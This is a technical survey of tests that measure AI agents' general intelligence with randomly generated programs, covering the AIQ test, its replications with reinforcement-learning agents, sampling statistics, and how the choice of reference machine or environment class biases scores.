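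In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) used patched versions of both extensions to test agents based on neural networks. These agents learn from the advantage of an action, an estimate of how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. According to the notes to xvado00's *AIQ-POA*, the code for these agents, the agents suffered numerical errors, most likely because the advantages were almost zero in some environments. That would happen wherever actions hardly affect the reward, but it could also happen once an agent has settled on the best action, so the errors are only weak evidence that uninformative programs remained.

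### Changing the odds instead of discarding programs

A generator can also draw promising programs more often. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of random programs in BrainPhoque, a language similar to BF. These programs produce sequences and don't interact with an agent. Sampling instructions non-uniformly instead of uniformly increased the yield of "interesting" programs 137-fold. Since a yield can't exceed 100%, less than 1% of the uniformly sampled programs must have been interesting.

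This change can preserve universality. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a computable distribution over programs still gives a universal mixture of sequences if every finite string of program symbols has some chance of appearing and the probability of a string shrinks to zero as it gets longer. Drawing programs from such a distribution is equivalent to generating them with fair coin flips for some other universal machine. Changing the odds in this way therefore amounts to choosing a different reference machine, whereas a filter like SDP removes programs altogether.

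Cowsik and colleagues let the odds of generating each program change during training. In their system, one neural network writes programs and another learns to predict the programs' output. The program writer earns rewards for sequences that build on what the predictor has recently been able to learn. For comparison, they trained predictors on programs drawn from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. They tested the predictors on real data such as text, images and music, which had not been used to update them. With the fixed distribution, performance improved much more slowly as computing power increased.

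Every program in both groups ran without errors, so validity can't explain the difference. Cowsik and colleagues write that only a small subset of programs produces useful sequences, and that this subset changes as the predictor improves. They first considered rewarding programs for being hard to predict, but adding random bytes can make a program arbitrarily hard to predict without giving the predictor anything to learn.

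## Why do most programs that run still test so little?

A tester may learn almost nothing from a program even if it produces output in time and responds to every action. Short programs come up repeatedly and contain little for an agent to discover. In long programs, which could contain more, much of the code cancels itself out, describes situations that agents never reach, or encodes noise.

### The same few short programs

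Suppose a language had exactly one program of each length: 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Their weights under the universal distribution would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so the four shortest would hold 15/16 of the total, or about 94%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a similar figure, with about 16 environments of complexity 4 or less holding about 95% of the weight. Their figure is only an illustration, because in a prefix-free language sixteen programs of up to 4 bits would use up all the weight.

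In the toy language, an agent that solved every environment up to 20 bits and none beyond would lose less than a millionth of the possible score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a genius who was careless with simple things would do badly. Discarding repeats doesn't help much, because the sample then becomes little more than a list of environments in order of complexity. Bill Hibbard proposed excluding environments below a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it is unclear where to set the minimum, that weak agents need the simple environments, and that large environments usually take more cycles to give a reliable score.

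How steeply probability falls with program length depends on the language. In BF with ten equally likely symbols, each extra instruction makes a program ten times less likely, but there are nine times as many programs of the new length. The total probability of each length therefore falls by only 10% per extra instruction, and 41% of raw draws have four instructions or fewer. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) shows that with 12-bit characters, the total probability looks almost flat over the first 1,000 bits, though it still falls geometrically.

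Even in BF, random sampling draws the shortest programs repeatedly. The program `,.#`, which returns the agent's action as its reward, makes up one in 1,000 raw draws and three in 1,000 programs with both a read and a write. A sample of 200,000 such programs would contain about 600 copies of it, but almost certainly no copies of any particular twenty-instruction program.

### Instructions that undo one another

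A random generator draws each instruction independently, whereas a human programmer chooses each one with the others in mind. Of the 81 ordered pairs of BF instructions, four do nothing: `+-`, `-+`, `><` and `<>`. A random string of 17 instructions, the mean length for programs with a read and a write, contains about 0.8 such pairs on average.

Longer runs of plus and minus signs cancel too. With five symbols, cell values wrap round, so a run of any length has the same effect as at most two signs. The million or so different runs of twenty signs have only five different effects. A comma or a `%` also erases whatever the program had stored in the current cell. As a program grows, its later instructions therefore undo or overwrite much of what the earlier ones did.

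Grau-Moya and colleagues shortened their random programs by deleting pairs of instructions that cancel out, unnecessary brackets and any code that first ran after the last output. This often removed a third of a program. They also selected programs with interesting output and measured which instructions tended to follow others. In the selected programs, a minus sign almost never followed a plus sign, and the output instruction was nearly twice as common as in uniform draws.

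Even with the 137-fold gain from sampling according to these patterns, 39 programs in 40 were still uninteresting.

An interesting program needs several instructions that work together. In the machine used by Cowsik and colleagues, `+[.++]` prints the odd numbers, which form an arithmetic sequence. They searched the output of 164 million uniformly drawn programs for arithmetic, geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences, and found only arithmetic ones. Their trained program writer produced all five kinds within 512 rounds of training.

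### Parts that agents never reach

A long program whose instructions all do something can still look simple to an agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions in which one sequence of *n* actions leads to a complex part, and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. The program has to describe the complex part, so the environment's complexity is high. With *n* = 20, a random agent has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance, about one in a million, of reaching the complex part.

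If a wrong action makes the complex part permanently unreachable, the agent gets one try per run. Unless there are clues to the right sequence along the way, intelligence doesn't help, and the best agent is no more likely than the worst to succeed on its first run.

An environment's complex behaviour can also be confined to a few cycles. In another of their examples, the environment always gives the same observation and reward, except in cycles whose number is a power of 2, when both depend on a complicated formula over the agent's earlier actions. A run of 100,000 cycles contains only 17 such cycles. With rewards from −100 to 100, an agent that worked out the formula would average at most 0.034 points per cycle more than one that got every such cycle wrong.

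Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that most highly complex environments are in effect collections of simpler ones, and that an agent usually encounters only the simple parts. Sampling longer programs therefore does less than one might hope to correct the dominance of simple environments.

### Long descriptions without a rule

Complexity is also high when there is no rule to find. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention an environment that has no pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats itself forever. Suppose it has two buttons, and a list of 1,000 coin tosses determines which one gives a reward in each cycle. Describing the list takes about 1,000 bits. No agent can beat chance the first time through, and afterwards any agent that remembers the list chooses correctly every cycle, so the environment tests little besides the size of an agent's memory. If the list never repeated, no agent could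 ever beat chance, and the environment would test nothing.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure in the 1980s that separates such arbitrary detail from the results of real computation. The logical depth of an object is the computing time that its shortest description needs to produce it. Since a slightly longer program may be much faster, the definition allows a few extra bits, *s*:

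$$D_s(x) = \min_{p}\{\, t(p) : U(p) = x,\ l(p) \le K(x) + s \,\}$$

Here $t(p)$ is the number of steps that program *p* takes. A long string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it with hardly any other work. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program contains the string and just copies it out. A perfect draughts opponent is deep because a short program can state the rules and search every possible continuation, but the search takes an enormous number of steps.

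Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that an environment with low Kolmogorov complexity will look simple. Deep environments are an exception, because a short program can play perfect draughts or generate rewards that look random to every agent. Their measure, Kt^max, rates such environments as complex because it includes computation time.

The time limits that make a generator usable exclude many deep environments. Even so, depth alone would not make an environment a good test, since one that scrambles its rewards with an unbreakable cipher can also be deep.

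### Complexity and difficulty

How hard an environment is for an agent depends on what the agent has to do to succeed. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines difficulty as the length of the simplest policy that does well enough:

$$\text{difficulty}(\mu) = \min_{\pi}\{\, l(\pi) : E[R(\pi, \mu)] \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\}$$

*R* is the policy's score in the environment, from 0 to 1, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, for example, a policy has to score at least 0.9 on average. Complexity and difficulty coincide for the letter series of the C-test, but in interactive environments they can be far apart:

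| Environment | Shortest program | Simplest policy that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Every action earns the top reward | Short | Any policy |
| Every action earns the lowest reward | Short | None, so the difficulty is infinite |
| The repeat game | Short | Always press a |
| 1,000 coin tosses, repeated for 100,000 cycles | About 1,000 bits | Memorise the list and reuse it |
| Draughts against a perfect opponent, with a draw as success | Short but very slow | Search every continuation, which is short but very slow |

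The many BF programs that pay by a trivial rule have a difficulty close to the minimum, whether they have four symbols or forty.

Policy length is a plausible measure of difficulty because the number of candidate policies doubles with each added bit. Suppose only the hidden part gives high reward in the environment that has one. A good policy then has to contain the right sequence of 20 actions, and an agent without hints may have to try about a million sequences. If the simple parts already give enough reward, the difficulty is low and the hidden part doesn't affect it.

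The definition also removes one reason for favouring easy environments. An agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot do well in any environment with a difficulty above 80, because it would then be a successful policy simpler than the definition allows. Since its success rate is zero beyond that point, a tester can give every level of difficulty the same weight without the total becoming infinite. Each level may still contain infinitely many environments, so the tester must weight the environments within a level unequally.

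If difficulty is measured by policy length alone, draughts counts as easy, because a short policy could succeed by searching for billions of years. Hernández-Orallo also considers adding the logarithm of the policy's computing time to its length, as in Kt. An agent with a short program may then succeed at any level of difficulty by computing for long enough, so equal weights are safe only if the test limits the agent's computing time.

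Finding the simplest successful policy takes a lot of computation, and Legg and Veness had designed the AIQ test to avoid such searches. Hernández-Orallo replies that a tester can do the search once, before any agent takes the test, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are better than thousands of useless ones. But the number of policies to search also doubles with each extra bit of length, so for most environments that aren't easy, a tester could show only that no very short policy succeeds.

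### Random programs as training data

Several experiments have found that neural networks benefit from training on the output of random programs. This seems to contradict the idea that most such programs contain nothing of interest. If that were true, a network should gain little from their output.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of BrainPhoque programs without filtering out uninteresting programs. The machine ignored unmatched brackets, so every program ran, and it stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Only about one program in 5,000 produced output without an obvious regular pattern. At publication, the researchers had not yet retrained the networks on output from an improved sampler.

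Some of what the networks learned nevertheless carried over to other tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, transferred best to sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last few.

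The networks also made larger errors on the output of longer programs. Length can therefore predict difficulty on average, at least for sequences, even though many individual programs are much simpler than they look.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random LSTMs instead of BF-like programs. Bloem fed random characters into a network with random weights, then passed some of the output through further random networks. Models trained on about 20 million of these sequences, and no real data, could predict real text and computer code better than a simple statistical model that counts which characters follow which. Larger models did better. With further training on Wikipedia text or Linux source code, the models also improved faster than models trained from scratch.

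The models still failed at some simple tasks, such as predicting strings in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. The statistical model did better than they did on most of the artificial test sets. The original random characters contain nothing to learn, and Bloem attributes the value of the training data to the computation that went into it. Bloem relates this to computational depth, which is close to logical depth.

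Results from Cowsik and colleagues suggest that models learn much less from undirected sampling than from selected programs. Their adaptively trained models reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, operating a stack and recalling associations, all of which they had to infer from examples. Models trained on programs from the fixed distribution showed little of this ability. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) also found that selection helps. Its method keeps a rewritten data-generating program only if training on the program's output improves performance on a chosen task, and the resulting programs beat randomly mutated ones.

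Unselected programs can help in training without being good test environments. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences (500,000 steps of 128 sequences each). If each sequence came from a new program, about 13,000 had no obvious regular pattern, and a network can learn from all of them. At the same rate, a test of 1,000 programs would have an 82% chance of including no sequences of this kind.

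The theory behind this kind of training doesn't require typical programs to be interesting either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states that the ideal universal predictor's total expected squared error in any computable environment is bounded by a multiple of the environment's complexity. This guarantee requires every environment to have some weight, however small. But a test score is an average, so an environment with a tiny weight barely affects it.

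Easy material can also help with training even if it is useless for testing. For example, a program that prints the same three symbols forever can help teach a network with random weights that patterns repeat. Once every agent in a test can recognise the repetition, the program no longer distinguishes stronger agents from weaker ones.

These networks only predict sequences and don't choose actions that affect what happens next, so the experiments don't show whether random programs can test exploration or planning. The BrainPhoque programs have no instruction for reading input, so the AIQ generator would have rejected them all.

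## Can a test made of random programs still rank agents?

A test made of random programs can rank simple learning agents. The AIQ test ranked a handful of them in the order its developers expected, even though about half of its programs give every competent learner roughly the same score. There is much less evidence about stronger agents.

### The 2011 experiments

Legg and Veness score an agent by its average reward per cycle across a sample of random programs, which keeps every score between −100 and 100.

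The main experiments used BF with five symbols and episodes of up to 100,000 cycles. Each agent faced 10,000 programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. Early and late rewards counted equally. Legg and Veness had considered discounting later rewards, but that would give the most weight to the first cycles, when an agent has learnt the least.

They tested six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
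|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations, and tries a random action a fixed fraction of the time |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of how much reward each action eventually leads to after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
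| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment from recent history and simulates possible futures before it acts |

MC-AIXI is an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer, developed by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011).

In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order shown in the table, with Random lowest and MC-AIXI highest. Random scored zero because a bit reverses the rewards of half the programs. The other five agents could have finished in 120 different orders, so they are unlikely to have finished in this one by luck.

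Shorter episodes gave the learners less time to learn, which lowered all their scores. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learns slowly and lost its lead. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do equally well in short episodes, but failed. So the ranking of agents by intelligence can depend on how long the test lasts, a problem that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid by capping the total reward.

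Legg and Veness also tested a single agent, MC-AIXI, at different levels of power. In episodes of 50,000 cycles, its score rose consistently as they let it simulate more futures. Letting its model use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

The ranking stayed the same after several small changes to the reference machine, such as swapping the reward and the observation on the output tape, but the modified machines were all variants of BF. Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that a badly chosen reference machine can cause serious problems for the measure. Legg and Veness answer that BF was the first and only machine they tried, which gives them some hope that it isn't a special case.

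### What useless programs cost

Suppose agent A earns 20 points more than agent B on average in useful programs, and this lead has a standard deviation of 40 across those programs. In useless programs, both agents earn the same score. Each agent's score has a standard deviation of 50 across all programs. The tester wants the measured gap to be four times its standard error, which makes the 95% margin of error about half the gap.

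| Share of useful programs | Gap between average scores | Programs needed if both agents face the same ones | Programs needed per agent if each faces its own sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 64 | 200 |
| 50% | 10 | 144 | 800 |
| 10% | 2 | 784 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. If both agents face the same programs, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.1 × (40² + 20²) − 2² = 196, so the tester needs 16 × 196 / 2² = 784 programs. If each agent faces a separate sample, the variance is 50² + 50² = 5,000, and the number rises to 20,000.

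A larger sample makes the measured gap more precise but doesn't widen it. A reader who sees scores of 52 and 50 may conclude that the agents are nearly equal, even though one scores 20 points higher in the environments where skill affects the score.

Programs with random rewards also add some noise, but little in long episodes. If the five rewards from −100 to 100 are equally likely, an agent's average reward over 100,000 cycles has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

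### Getting more out of each run

The third and fourth columns of the table differ because of a technique called common random numbers, which Legg and Veness use to compare two agents. Both agents run in the same programs, so neither can win by drawing an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

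The covariance is zero when the two agents are tested on separate samples, but it is usually positive when they share programs, because a program that gives one agent a high reward tends to do the same for the other. Sharing programs helps most when a developer wants to know whether a small change has improved an agent.

Legg and Veness also run every program twice, once with its normal rewards and once with the signs reversed. If a program always gives −100, the two runs average exactly zero, so a useless program like this no longer distorts the score. The gain was massive for Random, whose results in the two runs nearly cancel, but typically less than a factor of 1.5 for the learners. In `,+.#`, for example, a learner soon finds the best action under either sign and gets nearly 100 both times, so the second run adds little information.

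The largest statistical gain, about fourfold, came from stratified sampling. The tester sorts programs into groups, or strata, whose total probabilities are known, and then combines the group averages:

$$\text{score} = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

Here $w_1$ is the probability that a random draw falls into the first group, and $m_1$ is the agent's average score in that group. Because the weights correct for uneven sampling, the tester can run more programs from some groups than from others. The most efficient number of programs to run from each group is proportional to the group's probability times the standard deviation of its scores.

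Suppose short programs make up 60% of draws and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, while long programs make up 40% and have a standard deviation of 60. Multiplying each share by its standard deviation gives 6 and 24, so out of 1,000 runs, 200 should use short programs and 800 long ones. If the agent averages 50 in the short programs and 30 in the long ones, its score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. These 1,000 runs estimate the score as accurately as about 1,770 plain random draws.

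The AIQ test groups programs by length and by whether they contain certain patterns of symbols. As the test runs, the sampler estimates each group's standard deviation and uses these estimates to adjust how much it samples from each group. When Legg and Veness tested HLQ(λ), this reduced the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and shifted sampling to programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

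The short programs still have their full weight of almost 40% in the score, so stratified sampling saves computing time without making the test any harder. It also concentrates on groups where a single agent's scores vary, which may not be the groups where different agents score differently. If half the programs in a group give every learner a score of 100 and the other half give 0, the sampler will run many of them, although they don't help show which learner is better.

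### Vadinský's replication

Legg and Veness published their scores only as graphs and gave few details of the agents' settings. Vadinský repeated the experiments in his 2018 paper on the test. He had already presented detailed results in December 2016, in the slides for a talk. There Vadinský compares the best result for each agent with the original one, using newly generated programs. A positive number means that the agent scored higher in the replication:

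| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents' highest scores put them in the same order as in 2011. At 100,000 cycles, the first four agents scored about one point lower than before, which is what a slightly harder sample of programs would produce.

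MC-AIXI did better than the original in short episodes and worse in long ones. Legg and Veness had not reported the original settings, so Vadinský tried 840 configurations. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, those that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8 points, compared with 49.5 for those that planned two to five cycles ahead. This is some of the best evidence that the sample contains more than trivial games, since planning further ahead shouldn't help where the reward depends only on the current action.

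Greater memory depth did not help. Among the better configurations, those with a depth of 8 averaged 51.9, and those with a depth of 16 or 32 averaged 50.0. Legg and Veness had wondered whether greater depth would help in episodes longer than 50,000 cycles, but it still did not help at 100,000 cycles.

When Vadinský sorted the 840 configurations into groups with similar settings, the group averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. He notes that results differed markedly between configurations of the same agent, and less between the agents overall. A fair comparison of two learning methods therefore requires searching for good settings for both.

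Legg and Veness found qualitatively similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, but the number of symbols made a difference in Vadinský's replication. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of possible actions grew, MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the order of the agents changed. Vadinský suggests that he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol version. Longer observations had no significant effect on average scores, and only MC-AIXI moved in the ranking.

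Vadinský concluded that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. Because the differences between agents were small, he also suspected that the test was not yet complex enough.

### Neural networks take the test

Vadinský's group at the Prague University of Economics and Business has produced most of the later results. For the 2023 master's thesis *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test*, Zeman updated the code and added two neural-network agents. This required some rebuilding because modern learning agents usually control the interaction with the environment, whereas in the AIQ test the environment controls it.

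Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) both directly adjust the probability of each action. VPG is the basic method, and PPO limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, both eventually reached about the same maximum score as ordinary Q-learning, the method behind Q(0) and Q(λ). In short episodes the differences were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learnt faster than VPG, as earlier research would suggest.

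Deep Q-learning replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. In the 2024 thesis *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, Dvořák tested two versions and used an evolutionary algorithm to look for good settings. Both finished near the top of the ranking, but they did not differ significantly from each other or from plain Q-learning.

A neural network is useful when there are too many possible observations for a table, as in a video game where each observation is an image. The standard AIQ test has only five observations, so with five actions the table has just 25 entries. The network has little opportunity to use its advantage on this test, so its tie with plain Q-learning doesn't show that the two methods are equally capable in general.

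The results for SARSA only partly matched expectations. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that judges actions by how it actually behaves afterwards, including its random exploratory actions. Kurek's *Evaluation of agent SARSA in the algorithmic IQ test* found that SARSA scored below Q-learning, as expected. But SARSA(λ), which also credits earlier actions, did slightly worse than plain SARSA, even though Q(λ) had beaten Q(0).

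In *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*, Marek added Dyna-Q, an agent that combines Q-learning with planning. It did better with fewer planning steps, although Marek warns that the evaluation was limited and the finding may be wrong. One possible reason is that Dyna-Q plans with a model it has learnt, and extra planning with a wrong model can reinforce its mistakes.

Even for a single method, the best settings depend on the length of the test. Dlouhý's *Explorative analysis of the effects of hyperparameters on Q-learning* covers 945 configurations of Q-learning in 10,000 environments. Configurations with higher learning and exploration rates improved quickly at first, but those with lower rates scored higher later.

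### Would the test separate strong agents?

The maximum possible score is unknown, so it's hard to tell how much better an agent could do. The maximum must be well below 100, because at least 17% of the programs in the original sample always give random rewards. No agent can expect more than zero from those, so the average can't exceed about 83. Programs with constant rewards lower the limit further.

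Much of the score is also easy to get. Another 34% of programs give rewards by a trivial rule, and an agent that finds the best action in each can earn up to 34 points from them. Freq, which ignores observations, can earn nearly all of these points. MC-AIXI's better configurations averaged only about 50 points in total.

Štipl measured this imbalance directly in *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, a thesis submitted in June 2026. Štipl searched for programs that solve each environment and rated its difficulty by the length and running time of the solution, much as Hernández-Orallo had proposed. Across 14 agents and 5,715 environments, the environments easier than the median determined 70% of the AIQ score.

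Štipl then gave each of the 13 observed difficulty levels the same weight, about 7.7%. The new scores differed significantly from the old ones. However, Štipl used two languages for the solutions, and the new scores separated agents significantly better with only one of them. The difficulty ratings also had a correlation of only −0.23 with the agents' performance, so they explain about 5% of its variation.

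A simpler change is to exclude short programs. In his dissertation, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, Vadinský added a minimum program length to the generator. He reports that this makes the test harder and its results less dependent on the reference machine.

Nobody appears to have published an AIQ score for a language model or any other leading AI system. Cost may be one reason. A full test of 10,000 programs, each run for 100,000 cycles, requires a billion actions. If a language model needed one call per action, at a tenth of a cent per call, the test would cost a million dollars. Episodes of 1,000 cycles would reduce that to $10,000, and might be long enough for a model that recognises simple rules quickly.

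## What does a test lose if its environments come from a restricted class?

Environments from a restricted class always work, and the tester can check their properties. But a strong enough agent can master the whole class, and an agent built for the class's structure has an advantage. A Turing-complete class removes only part of this bias, because its scores still depend on the reference machine.

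### What the common restricted classes guarantee

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a table with one row for each combination of state and action. The row gives the reward, the observation and the next state. With two states, two actions, two observations and two rewards, the table has four rows with eight options each, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 machines. Computing a response takes a single table lookup, and a generator can draw a machine by filling in the rows at random.

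The tester can also check such a machine by working backwards from the last cycle. In that cycle, the highest possible total from each state is the highest reward the table lists for it. In each earlier cycle, it is the largest sum of an action's reward and the highest total from the state that action leads to. For 1,000 states, 3 actions and 100 cycles, this takes 300,000 sums, whereas checking every action sequence would mean checking about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them. A second pass finds the lowest totals, and the agent can still affect its score wherever the highest and lowest totals differ. A third pass averages over the actions to give a random agent's expected total.

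Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a restricted class of environments in which each state has a fixed reward. They require that the agent can reach every state, that it can always get to a state with a different reward, and that an endless random walk earns an average reward of zero. They suggest using these environments to assess learners before moving on to richer languages.

A Markov decision process adds chance. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that can observe the state needs no memory of earlier cycles. Many board games fit this description. Insa Cabrera notes that many learning methods assume a Markov decision process, but he rejects it as the basis of a general test. In many real problems, part of the state is hidden, especially when several individuals see the situation differently.

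Grids and mazes add a space in which objects can move. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example, two objects called Good and Evil move around a grid of 9 × 9 cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Anything that leaves the grid on one side returns on the opposite side. The agent's reward depends on its distance *d* from each object:

$$r = \frac{1}{d_{\text{Good}} + 1} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{Evil}} + 1}$$

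In the long run, an agent that moves at random is equally likely to be in any cell. On average it is as close to Good as to Evil, so its expected reward is zero whatever paths these two objects take. If Good always moves left, another agent can wander until it gets a reward above 0.5, which happens only in Good's cell, and then keep moving left to stay with Good.

A rule grammar builds a game by choosing from lists of parts. Five board sizes, ten sets of moves and four winning conditions give 200 games, all with legal rules. Insa Cabrera cites Barney Pell's 1994 work as an example. A grammar can guarantee that every game ends, for instance by including a move limit, but the first player may still win every time.

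### The ceiling

A finite set of environments can't separate agents above some level of ability. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard raises this objection to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test and uses a guessing game to show how the limit arises. In each round, the agent and the environment each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The agent wins if the choices match, and the environment uses the agent's earlier choices to avoid a match.

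Suppose the environment is a finite-state machine with at most three states, which allows 46,916 possible tables. An agent can list them all. Each round, it chooses what the first machine on the list would choose, then crosses off every machine that would have chosen differently from the real one. Each loss removes at least the first machine, so the agent loses at most 46,915 rounds and wins all the others.

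An agent that follows the majority of the remaining machines loses at most 15 rounds, because each loss removes at least half the list. In a short test, this second agent would score far higher than the first. Over an unlimited number of rounds, both agents' averages approach the maximum in every environment in the class, so those averages can't distinguish the agents. Hibbard therefore records both the largest class an agent can master and how long it takes to master a class.

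Environments with more states can challenge more capable agents. For any number of states *m*, Hibbard constructs a larger environment that eventually beats every agent with at most *m* states. Ten-state environments already have about 10²⁶ possible transition tables, far too many for an agent to list.

Hibbard also proves a version for programs on a universal machine. For any computable time limit, a single agent eventually predicts every program that stays within it, even though infinitely many programs do. So in this game, a step limit like the AIQ test's also creates a ceiling. The agent in the proof is impractical, because in round *n* it runs every program of up to *n* bits.

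Without a time limit, the universal class has no ceiling, although the Legg-Hutter weights still leave complex environments almost no influence on the score.

### Agents built for the class

Insa Cabrera objects that a two- or three-dimensional grid favours humans and the many other animals that can find their way around such spaces. Blind people and some other animals could be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

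Software can have the same advantage. Suppose an agent in the 9 × 9 grid sees the number of its current cell. If it has no idea of space, it has to learn where each of four moves leads from each of 81 cells, or 324 facts in all. In a test of 100 cycles, it can try less than a third of these moves. An agent with a built-in map knows where they all lead before it starts. Hernández-Orallo avoids this particular advantage in his Λ environment class by replacing the grid with cells that can be connected in any pattern.

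Whether the advantage is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend restricted classes for measuring particular abilities, such as solving mazes or predicting sequences. Performance on a grid is reasonable evidence of navigation ability but weak evidence of general intelligence.

### The price of a description

In a test of fixed length, a finite-state machine can reproduce any deterministic computable environment by using a separate state for every sequence of actions the agent may have taken. With 5 actions and 10 cycles, that makes 2,441,406 states and a transition table of over 12 million rows. Restricting the test to finite-state machines loses the short description, since a program of a few lines may produce the same behaviour as the whole table.

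A generator that favours short descriptions can make regular environments very unlikely if its language is not universal. Insa Cabrera warns that in a non-universal grammar, a space of 100 identical cells may be 100 times as complex as a single cell. If one cell takes 5 bits, the space takes 500. A universal language can describe the same space using one cell, the number 100 and a loop, in perhaps 40 bits. If each extra bit halves an environment's probability, the space would be 2⁴⁶⁰ times less likely under the grammar than under the universal language.

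The grammar also ranks environments by complexity in the wrong order. Twenty cells without any pattern take 100 bits, so they count as much simpler than 100 identical cells. Large worlds with a simple rule, which reward an agent for generalising, become as rare as large worlds with no rule.

Adding a "repeat" instruction to the grammar solves the problem for identical cells, but not for cells whose contents follow the powers of two or the primes. Each further instruction covers another kind of pattern. A universal language covers every computable pattern and adds at most a fixed amount to the description length. However, no algorithm can then compute every complexity exactly unless the measure also counts running time, as Kt^max does.

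### Universal machines can be unfair too

Two universal machines *U* and *V* can disagree about the complexity of an object only up to the invariance constant, which is set by the length of the interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c(U, V)$$

This is enough for predicting sequences, because the limit on a universal predictor's errors is proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors, which hardly matter in a long sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that acts has no such guarantee, because one wrong action can make all later rewards unreachable.

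A small example shows how little it takes to reverse a ranking. In environment A, pressing button a in the first cycle earns 1 in every cycle from then on, and pressing b earns 0 forever. In environment B, the buttons are the other way round. Agent X presses a first, and agent Y presses b first. On machine *U*, the program 0 produces A, the program 10 produces B, and anything after 11 runs on an ordinary universal machine. Machine *V* is the same except that A and B change places:

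| Environment | Weight on *U* | Weight on *V* | X's average reward | Y's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| All others together | At most 1/4 | At most 1/4 | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |

On *U*, X scores more than 0.5 and Y less than 0.5, however well Y does in all the other environments. On *V*, Y scores higher than X. Both machines are universal, and the complexities they assign to any environment differ by at most one bit.

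Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that a universal machine can be chosen so that an agent's score depends almost entirely on any one environment. The program 1 produces the chosen environment, which gets a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 never halt. After eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. All other environments together have a weight below 0.001, so an agent's score is half its result in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001. Hibbard concludes that the Legg-Hutter measure can be unbiased only if the choice of universal machine is constrained.

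Leike and Hutter show that for some machines, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

They also construct a universal machine on which all agents tie. For a test of 100 cycles with two buttons, every program begins with 100 extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the buttons for that cycle. A generator draws these bits by coin flips, so averaged across programs, the presses that reach the environment are random, whatever the agent does.

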